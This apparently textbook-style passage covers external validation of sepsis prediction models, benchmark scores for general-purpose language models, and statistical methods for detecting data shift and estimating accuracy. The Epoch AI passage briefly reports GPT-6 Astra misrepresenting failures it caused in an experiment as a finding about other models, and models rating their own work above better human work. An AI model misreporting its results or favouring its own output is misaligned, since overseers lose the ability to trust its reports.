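Researchers usually report such a model's accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

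*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, it would catch about 23, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

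At least two of the four causes probably contributed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Part of the gap therefore came from the different definitions of sepsis, and the model may have done no worse than before by Epic's own measure.

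The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection, so this cue makes a model look accurate when it mostly follows the doctors' judgement. The cue is little help when nobody has noticed the problem yet, which is when the model is meant to be used.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

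Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the systems, the researchers found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

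| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Correct alerts at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at all four systems, where the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But the second version's performance still varied, and a threshold that worked at one system would not work at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

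The researchers attribute much of the variation to the mix of patients. The model did better at hospitals where more sepsis cases began before patients arrived. Cases that begin during a hospital stay are more complex and harder to predict, and specialist centres such as Michigan have more of them.

Some of the differences came from hospital routines. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and before a blood count was available, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Catching 60% of Michigan's remaining cases means catching about 42% of all its sepsis cases.

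Wong and colleagues also warn that the alerts may have influenced the labels. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. The rate of sepsis did not rise when the hospitals switched versions, but this is only partly reassuring because the first version had also been sending alerts.

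In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the scores from doctors. They ran the second version of the model during 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one health system and checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits counted as sepsis | AUROC |
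|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients, the model and its scores were identical, so the change in definition alone accounts for the 0.09 difference in AUROC. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth. The model ranked patients better by SEP-1 than by the definition it was trained on, so changing what counts as a correct answer does not always lower the AUROC.

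Dutta and colleagues' results also show how much measured accuracy depends on the mix of patients. The AUROC of 0.89 covers everyone, including the 68% of patients who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and the model could easily rank most of them below the patients who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that planned to use the model only on its wards would expect too much of it if it relied on the higher figure.

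To check whether the model depended on doctors' suspicions, the researchers kept only the scores from before certain orders. Under Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, which suggests that the second version relies less on the cue that weakened the first. The AUROC fell to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. This drop is harder to interpret because the filter also changes which patients are compared, and a measure that gives more weight to correct alerts improved.

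Other sepsis models have transferred well. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University Hospital, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) reports that Sepsis Watch performed strongly across different health systems, but that such results remain uncommon.

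A model may score low at a new hospital because it transferred badly or because the patients there are harder for any model to predict. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, used a design that can separate these explanations. They trained one version of a model on intensive care patients in Boston and another on patients in Amsterdam, then tested each version in both cities. If both versions do badly in Amsterdam, its patients are probably harder to predict, but if only the Boston version does, it transferred badly. They also trained a third version on both groups, which can show whether one model can serve both cities.

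### Whether old accuracy predicts new accuracy

A hospital choosing between two models may have test results only from the old setting. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that such results are often a good guide to accuracy in a new one. They compared many image models on pairs of data sets, such as wildlife photographs from two different sets of cameras. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old, using a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. This relationship held across different types of model and amounts of training, and it was more precise than one would expect from theories like Ben-David and colleagues'.

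The line relating new accuracy to old accuracy usually lies below the line where the two are equal, so accuracy can drop a lot even when the correlation is strong. Suppose one model scores 90% at the old hospital and 75% at the new one, and another scores 94% and 82%. A third model that scores 92% at the old hospital would probably score about 78% at the new one. To find the line, though, someone first has to label messages from the new hospital.

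Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation was weaker for some artificially degraded images and for a set of tissue images from several hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues found real data sets on which the models that did better in the old setting did worse in the new one. They argued that earlier researchers could have missed such cases because of how they selected their models. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features in the data can reverse the correlation.

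In the phone number example, a model that uses the number might sort 95% of messages correctly at the main hospital and 70% at the clinics, while one that ignores it might score 92% and 85%. Someone choosing by the old test would then pick the worse model for the clinics.

These findings are compatible because accuracy in the old setting predicts accuracy in a new one well when the better models lead for reasons that apply in both, and poorly when their lead comes from local cues. Hospitals differ in their forms, equipment and doctors' habits, so medical models have many local cues to learn. An old test can still rule out a model that is much worse than the others, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence that a model will do better at a new hospital.

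### Scope without a fixed list of tasks

Epic's model has one task, so it is fairly clear when a hospital uses it outside its scope. A general-purpose language model has no such defined task. Its developer designs it to attempt almost anything people can express in text, but can test only a small sample of those uses. Many developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot check whether a new task resembles it.

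Developers and buyers therefore rely on benchmark scores to predict performance on tasks that the benchmarks do not contain. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which can hide differences between tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

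Epoch AI, a research group, has also tested how well models do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the first round, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that each task has a list of requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share that the model's work met. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

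In practice, 65% was a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

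In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data center. The models also ranked their own work above better work by people, so an operator should be cautious about letting a model approve its own output.

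The October pair had nearly tied on the index and tied on the work, so the index was a good guide for them but a poor one in the other case. The 17-point gap also comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies by about 20 points from task to task, its average over that many tasks has a standard error of six points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but it could be much smaller, or reversed, on another organisation's work.

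Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a different order in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering.

A benchmark's results depend as much on its standard for success as on its choice of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which an AI's work was at least as good as a paid professional's. A model that meets most of a client's requirements on every project can still score zero by this standard. The best result was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark first appeared.

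None of these results shows how well a general-purpose model would sort the hospital's messages. The hospital has to test the model within a narrower scope that it defines itself, for example "sorting messages in English from adult patients of these five clinics to one of four desks, with at least 90% correct at each clinic". This scope is related to the legal idea of an intended purpose, but it is a technical record of where the hospital has evidence.

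If the staff later ask the same model to draft replies, the messages and the patients stay the same, but the task is outside that scope. A draft can be polite and fluent but medically wrong, and no test of sorting would have measured that. The hospital would need new test cases and criteria, and clinicians to judge the drafts. Adding the children's clinic would also take the system outside its scope, even though the model's training data probably included a great deal about babies.

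## Measuring how far the data have moved

A hospital that has defined the scope of its message sorter needs to notice when new messages stop resembling the ones it tested the sorter on. It can compare the text of new messages with that of older ones on the day they arrive, long before anyone records which desk each one should have gone to. Many formulas can make this comparison, but the result depends first on which older messages the hospital uses.

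### Choosing the reference data and the time window

The best reference data are usually cases on which somebody has measured the model's accuracy. The hospital's figure of 92.5% came from 1,000 test messages, so if new messages look very different from those, the hospital has reason to doubt the figure. Training data can be a worse choice because developers often add examples of rare cases to help a model learn them, so ordinary traffic differs from the training data from the first day.

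A reference can stay fixed or move forward. Suppose the share of unusual messages rises by one percentage point a month. If the hospital compares each month with the one before, it will see only tiny changes, although accuracy falls by three points over a year. A fixed reference shows the accumulated change. But if it contains only summer messages, it may trigger an alarm every winter, so the hospital might compare each January with the previous January. A moving reference is better for finding when a sudden change happened, such as the introduction of a new web form.

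The length of the time window matters too. If unusual messages normally make up 10% of each day's traffic but reach 50% on one day, their share for the month rises only to 11.3%. A daily window would show the problem clearly, but it contains fewer messages, so chance has a larger effect.

The training data of a large language model are rarely available as a reference. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index had added new criteria and companies. Researchers can estimate the mix of training data indirectly, as *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) did by testing models on samples from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. These estimates are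 rough, because even a model that had seen every source exactly once got different ranges of scores for different sources.

A complete copy of the training data would not solve the problem, because a language model may sort a hospital's messages well even though they differ enormously from the web as a whole. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly unfamiliar data are hard to define for such models. To be sure that an input was new, its researchers trained a small model from scratch on stories without spelling mistakes, and then introduced misspellings.

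An operator of a language model therefore has to use, as its reference, its own test cases or an early period of use in which people checked the answers. It should also record the model's instructions and tools, because *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new tools, new laws and new styles of prompt among the shifts that affect language models. The paper also notes that users adapt to a model's behaviour. If patients learn that the word "urgent" gets a faster reply, messages from the first month will soon be out of date as a reference.

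### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares how cases divide among categories. If *q* is a category's share of the reference data and *p* is its share of the new data, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

Each category adds zero or a positive amount to the sum, so increases and decreases do not cancel out. For continuous quantities such as age, the user must first divide the range into intervals, often ten.

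Suppose the hospital has a rule for recognising unusual messages from their text. If the split between routine and unusual messages moves from 90/10 to 80/20, the index is

(0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8/0.9) + (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.012 + 0.069 = 0.08

By convention, a value below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value suggests that the model should be rebuilt.

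| Share of unusual messages | PSI | Customary response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | Investigate | 94.5% |
| 10% (reference) | 0 | None | 92.5% |
| 20% | 0.08 | None | 90% |
| 30% | 0.27 | Rebuild | 87.5% |
| 50% | 0.88 | Rebuild | 82.5% |

When the share is 20%, the index triggers no alarm, although accuracy has fallen by 2.5 points, which means 250 more misdirected messages a day at the planned volume of 10,000. At 2%, it triggers an alarm even though accuracy has improved. The index also depends heavily on the reference. If the share rises from 10% to 22% over a year, comparison with a fixed reference gives 0.11, while the first month-to-month comparison gives only 0.001.

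The customary levels come from credit scoring. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and the levels to a 1994 book by Lewis, who gave the levels in an example without linking them to a particular size of shift or to sampling error. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, found that people used the levels without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

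Potgieter and colleagues calculated the effect of applying the 0.25 level to samples of different sizes. They used ten equally common categories and simulated a million samples for each case.

| Cases in the new sample | Alarms with no real change | Alarms with a real change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.03% |

The same real change sets off an alarm in more than half of the smallest samples and almost none of the largest, so an alarm may mean only that the sample was small. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) found an even stronger effect in a simulation of 30 days of monitoring. All the data came from the same census table, so every alarm was false. With the alarm level set at 0.2, PSI produced an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases and on about two days with 200. Singh's table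 has 14 columns, some with rare categories, which probably explains why false alarms were so much more common than in the other simulation.

Error bars can help in interpreting a PSI value. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, give an approximate standard error for PSI and point out that it is the same quantity as the Jeffreys divergence, a measure from the 1940s. For the hospital's PSI of 0.08, with 1,000 messages in each sample, the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.11, so the hospital cannot tell whether the true value is above 0.1. In the paper's loan data, a sharp rise in April 2020 had a very wide interval because lockdown had reduced applications to as few as 82 in a week. A smaller but lasting rise that began in May had a narrower interval.

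Burakov and Sudjianto advise checking whether the interval excludes zero before acting. This works reasonably well with two categories but not with ten, because PSI cannot be negative and chance differences in all ten categories add up. If the categories are equally common and the two samples are large and the same size, the interval from their formula would exclude zero in about nine of ten comparisons even when nothing had changed.

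A simulation avoids this problem. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues describe how to draw many random samples of the right size from the reference shares and calculate the PSI for each. The analyst then treats an observed PSI as significant only if it exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones. For ten equal categories, this threshold is a little under 0.2 with 100 cases and under 0.02 with 1,000. Du Pisanie and colleagues also note that PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the two samples. Many programs add a small number to empty categories, but the result then depends on that number.

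### Comparing one quantity at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test avoids dividing a quantity into intervals. For every value *x*, it takes the share of cases at or below *x* in each sample, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

*D* = max over *x* of |F_old(*x*) − F_new(*x*)|

If 40% of the old messages and 25% of the new ones have 50 words or fewer, the gap at 50 words is 0.15. With large samples of *n* and *m* cases, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*). This threshold is 0.19 for 100 messages in each sample and 0.06 for 1,000, so a gap of 0.15 is significant only in the larger samples. The test works only for values with a natural order, such as lengths or ages, and not for unordered categories such as desks.

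Unlike the gap *D*, the **Wasserstein distance** depends on how far the values have moved. It is the smallest average distance the old values would have to move to become the new ones. For two samples of equal size, one can compute it by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between values of the same rank. If three old messages have 20, 40 and 60 words and three new ones have 30, 50 and 100, the distance is (10 + 10 + 40)/3 = 20 words. If the longest new message had 1,000 words instead, the distance would rise to 320 words, while *D* would stay at one third.

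This sensitivity is useful if very long messages are the problem, but a single pasted document can dominate the result. The distance also has the same units as the data, so no single alarm level suits both message length in words and age in years. A user can rescale each quantity or find an alarm level by simulation.

Checking each quantity separately creates two further problems. With 14 independent quantities and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes real changes harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in how quantities combine. Suppose older patients used to write the long messages and younger patients the short ones, and now it is the other way round. The distributions of age and message length are the same as before, so neither test detects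 the change.

### Comparing many quantities together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a function *k*, called a kernel, that gives two identical cases a similarity of 1 and very different cases a similarity near 0. One common choice is *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/σ), where ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the distance between the cases and σ determines how quickly similarity falls. Then

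MMD² = mean *k*(old, old) + mean *k*(new, new) − 2 × mean *k*(old, new)

If pairs of old messages have an average similarity of 0.60, pairs of new messages 0.58, and pairs of one old and one new message 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To test whether chance could explain this difference, software pools all the messages, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and repeats the calculation, often 1,000 times. The difference is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 0.18 or higher.

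MMD can detect the reversal of age and length, but it requires computing a similarity for every pair of cases. Two samples of 10,000 have about 200 million pairs. The result also depends on the kernel. When Singh changed only the age column in the census table, by 5 to 20 years, MMD with default settings almost never detected the change, while the KS test detected it on up to 90% of days. One likely reason is that the kernel adds up differences across all the columns, so the unchanged columns can mask the change in a single column.

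Another method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The user labels old cases 0 and new cases 1, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If the old and new sets are the same size and have the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test cases, its accuracy would exceed 53% by chance only about 3% of the time.

The classifier can also pick out the most distinctive new cases for a person to review. But it uses any difference it can find, even one that the hospital's own model ignores, such as a new footer. It also needs enough cases for both training and testing.

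### Turning text and images into numbers

Most of these methods need numbers, so an embedding model first converts each text or image into a vector, a list of numbers. Items with similar content usually get similar vectors. The operator then compares the vectors instead of the original items.

This step can hide a change in the inputs, because many inputs can share one vector. Software that averages a fixed vector for each word gives "the fever went and the pain came" and "the pain went and the fever came" the same result. More advanced models take word order into account, but they may still give nearly the same vector to messages about 10 mg and 100 mg of a drug.

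Updating the embedding model causes the opposite problem. The vectors change although the messages do not, so the comparison suggests a shift that never happened. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) notes that safety classifiers built on embeddings typically rely on the embeddings staying stable across updates. After an update, the hospital should therefore convert the reference messages again with the new version.

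Text vectors can also make a test's error rate unreliable. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared texts by people with texts by GPT-4, using vectors from a multilingual embedding model. Most tests could separate the two groups with moderately large samples, but the original version of the paper's own test could produce false alarms at a different rate from the one set. An operator can check a test's false alarm rate by repeatedly using it to compare two random halves of the reference data.

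### How well the methods detect change

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of these methods. It used two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, and changed the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The table gives the share of these shifts that each method detected at the 5% level, for different numbers of new images.

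| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the output probabilities of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on vectors from an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

They tested the output probabilities of a classifier trained to recognise the images rather than to detect shifts. An operator who already has such a model can monitor its outputs with little extra work. This works if the shift changes the outputs. If messages about babies happened to receive the same mix of desks and confidence levels as messages about adults, comparing outputs would not reveal the shift.

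The averages combine easy and hard cases. With 1,000 images, KS tests on output probabilities detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. They detected 84% of shifts that affected all the images and 54% of those that affected a tenth. When a hospital adds one small clinic, any shift is harder to detect because it affects only a small share of the messages, so the hospital would do better to compare that clinic's messages separately.

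Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* and got similar detection rates, with average differences of three to five percentage points. They then tested the methods on 137.5 million rows from the online shop Trendyol. The table had no real outcomes, so they created artificial labels and changed the rule for some of them partway through, leaving the inputs unchanged. Each test compared both inputs and labels with a fixed reference.

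When the change affected 5% to 10% of labels, a faster approximation of MMD raised an alarm in 80% of the changed blocks of data and 3% of the unchanged ones. A version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over random directions detected 83% of the changed blocks but raised false alarms in about 10% of the unchanged ones. Neither method was useful when less than 0.6% of labels changed, and MMD detected none of those cases. These rates are imprecise because each scenario ran once and had at most 21 changed blocks. The researchers also measured MMD's false alarms partly on the same unchanged blocks they had used to set its alarm level.

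The KS test raised an alarm in every block, whether or not the labels had changed. Two columns held ID numbers, and the researchers had drawn the reference rows and the new rows from their tables in different ways. This alone produced a gap of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the real change. An operator should remove such columns and draw both samples the same way before applying any formula.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared three free software packages on aerial photographs. They trained models on one collection and tested for a shift with groups of 16, 32 or 64 images from two others. Larger groups generally made detection easier. The Cramér-von Mises test is related to the KS test but adds up squared gaps over the whole range instead of taking the largest gap. It detected most shifts with only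 16 images.

Methods that judged one image at a time were often faster but much less accurate. On one pair of collections, their AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The score for groups of images counts only shifted groups, so a package that always raised an alarm would get 100%. Anyone choosing a package should also test how often it raises an alarm on unchanged data.

Results from different studies are hard to combine. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) criticises earlier work for using oversimplified artificial data, incompatible measures of success and settings that researchers did not fully explain. It tests 14 methods on seven real data sets with controlled changes. An operator can run a similar test by altering a copy of its own data, for example replacing a tenth of the hospital's messages with unusual ones,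 and recording how soon each method detects the change.

### Detectable changes and harmful changes

With enough data, a test can detect changes too small to matter. Suppose the hospital compares two sets of a million messages and finds that the share with 50 words or fewer has risen from 40% to 40.2%. The KS gap is 0.002, just above the threshold of 0.0019 for significance at the 5% level. If the gap arose because 0.2% of messages changed from routine to unusual, accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. The same gap could matter more if those 2,000 messages were all about chest pain and the model misdirected them.

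du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example, in which the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a *p*-value of 0.15%, so the change is highly significant, but they argue that few practitioners would consider it important. They propose a measure of effect size that does not grow with the sample. For each category, it divides the change in share by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and then averages the results using the reference shares as weights. The bank's change scores 0.01, well below their suggested alarm level of 0.1. The hospital's move from 90/10 to 80/20 scores 0.33, so this measure would catch the case that PSI missed.

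Effect size still describes the change in the data, not the harm to a particular model. In Almansour and Tonguz's experiment, the same change of photographs lowered one model's accuracy by 14 percentage points and another's by 7. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from angles in one half of a full rotation and tested it on photographs from the other half. The two sets differed greatly, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

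To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues selected the new images that looked least like the old ones and checked the model's answers on those. This requires labels, but far fewer than checking every image would. Because the selected images are the most unusual, the model's accuracy on them is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of overall accuracy. The next section covers methods for estimating overall accuracy.

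Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a way to detect harmful changes without new labels in models that make predictions about a table from labelled examples in their input. Their method briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a small set of old, labelled cases while contradicting its original answers on the new ones. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, so the model does worse on the labelled cases. When the new cases are very different, the model can do both, so the method raises an alarm if the error on the labelled cases is unusually low.

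On 14 data sets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The comparison may somewhat favour the method, because the researchers used data with known shifts when choosing how fast the model should retrain, and their guarantee about false alarms does not cover this choice. Their proof that the method works applies only to extreme shifts, and none of the ten data sets they checked met the proof's conditions.

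No method that uses only inputs can detect a pure concept shift. Suppose the wound nurse's clinic has already used the hospital's system for a year when the nurse starts work. The mix of messages stays the same, but wound messages should now go to a different desk, so accuracy at the clinic falls by 3.8 percentage points, as in the earlier example. PSI, the KS gap, the Wasserstein distance and MMD all stay at zero apart from chance variation, and a classifier cannot distinguish the old messages from the new.

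Pullu and colleagues tested methods for detecting change on five families of artificial data in which the right answers changed but the inputs did not. Tests that examined one input at a time detected nothing in four families, and they succeeded in the fifth because of an error in how the data had been generated. MMD and the Wasserstein-based test detected the change in all five when given the right answers as well as the inputs.

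They also suggest adding a model's predictions when the right answers are unavailable. This can help with other kinds of shift, but not here, because a model with the same weights and settings gives the same predictions for the same inputs. To detect the wound nurse's arrival from data, the hospital would need to know the right desk for at least some of the clinic's new messages.

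## Estimating accuracy when correct answers are late or missing

A bank that uses a model to approve loans waits months to learn which borrowers default. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples of delay. A company may confirm a fraud only after a customer disputes the charge, and a subscription service knows that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity. Some labels never arrive. For example, the bank cannot find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

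The hospital learns the correct desk for a message when a clerk notices that it was misrouted and forwards it. If the appointments desk instead answers an urgent message by offering a date next week, the error may go unrecorded. Counting only forwarded messages as errors therefore overstates the model's accuracy.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal accuracy

In the wound nurse example, the text, the model's outputs, its confidence and the main hospital's old labelled messages are the same whether wound messages belong with urgent care or with the nurse. A method that uses only these data must give the same estimate in both cases, although the true accuracies differ by 3.8 percentage points. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 1.9 points in one of the cases, and collecting more messages would not lower that minimum.

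In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that old labelled data and new inputs determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(*y* | *x*) for that data.

Even knowing that a shift is one of the standard kinds may not be enough. In the earlier flu example, 80% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients had a fever. With flu at 5%, a model that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever is right 89.5% of the time. Now suppose the share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 31%:

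- If an outbreak caused the rise (label shift), 30% of patients now have flu, and accuracy is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 90% = 87%.
- If people with a fever have simply become more likely to see a doctor (covariate shift), only 30% of those with a fever have flu, as before. Accuracy is then 0.31 × 29.6% + 0.69 × 98.8% = 77%.

The count of fevers cannot show which figure is right. Every method below needs an assumption to choose between such possibilities.

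### Reweighting old labelled cases

Under covariate shift, the hospital can reuse its old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of message that have become more common:

estimated accuracy = average over old cases of *w*(*x*) × (1 if the model was right, 0 if wrong)

where *w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*)/P_old(*x*). The earlier forecast of 82.5% for the new clinics is an example. Unusual messages went from 10% to 50% of the traffic, so each old one gets a weight of 5, and each routine one gets 0.56. Under label shift, the weights depend on the right answer instead, and the operator has to infer the new frequency of each answer from the model's outputs.

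Whole messages rarely repeat, so nobody can count how often each one occurs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes one shortcut, grouping cases by the model's confidence and reweighting the groups. This adds the assumption that the model is as accurate at a given confidence level as it used to be.

Reweighting fails if the right answers change, or if the new cases include a kind missing from the old data, such as messages about babies. Large weights also reduce precision, so an estimate of accuracy at the clinics based on the hospital's 1,000 old labels is about as precise as one based on 270 labels from the clinics.

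The old labels may also be unrepresentative because some cases were more likely to be labeled than others. If staff check every flagged message but only one in twenty of the others, each checked unflagged message should count twenty times. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for selective labels and covariate shift together. On intensive care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than estimates that corrected for only one. Such a correction works only if the recorded data explain which cases were labeled and every kind of case had some chance of being labeled.

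### Reproducing the change on old data

Recorded data can change even when the behaviour it records has not. Leest and colleagues use a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a database error replaces some people's activity with zero, which is unrelated to whether they plan to leave. Reweighting treats both drops as a change in the subscribers. Another method, optimal transport, assumes that only the recording changed. It matches new cases to old labelled ones and gives them the same labels.

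The researchers created each situation and measured how far the estimates were from the model's true F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of leavers found.

| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
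| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the change it assumes. For the other change, and for the mixture, it does worse than ignoring the shift.

Counterfactual model testing estimates how well the model would have done on old labelled cases if they had come from the new population and passed through the faulty software. The operator first identifies the faults from records such as failed database lookups, then reproduces them in the old cases. For example, if 60% of new cases lack an age, the operator deletes ages from old cases until 60% of those lack one too, and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then reweights the old cases to match the new population, using only variables that the faults did not affect, runs the model on them and scores its output against the old labels.

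Leest and colleagues tested this on 12 data sets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with known population differences, and on data about subscriptions, trip durations and loans. They inserted missing values, outdated values and inconsistent codes, and used three types of model. This table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing:

| Data | Old accuracy, unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Counterfactual testing |
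|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| Subscriptions | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
| Loans | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |

The method also did best in most of the other comparisons. One exception was the F1 score on loans with missing values, where keeping the old score gave a smaller error (2.90 against 3.39).

The test conditions favoured the method because the researchers inserted the faults themselves and told it which ones were present. Its error grew when they hid some of four simultaneous faults from it. They did not compare it with methods based on confidence or disagreement, so how it ranks against them is unknown.

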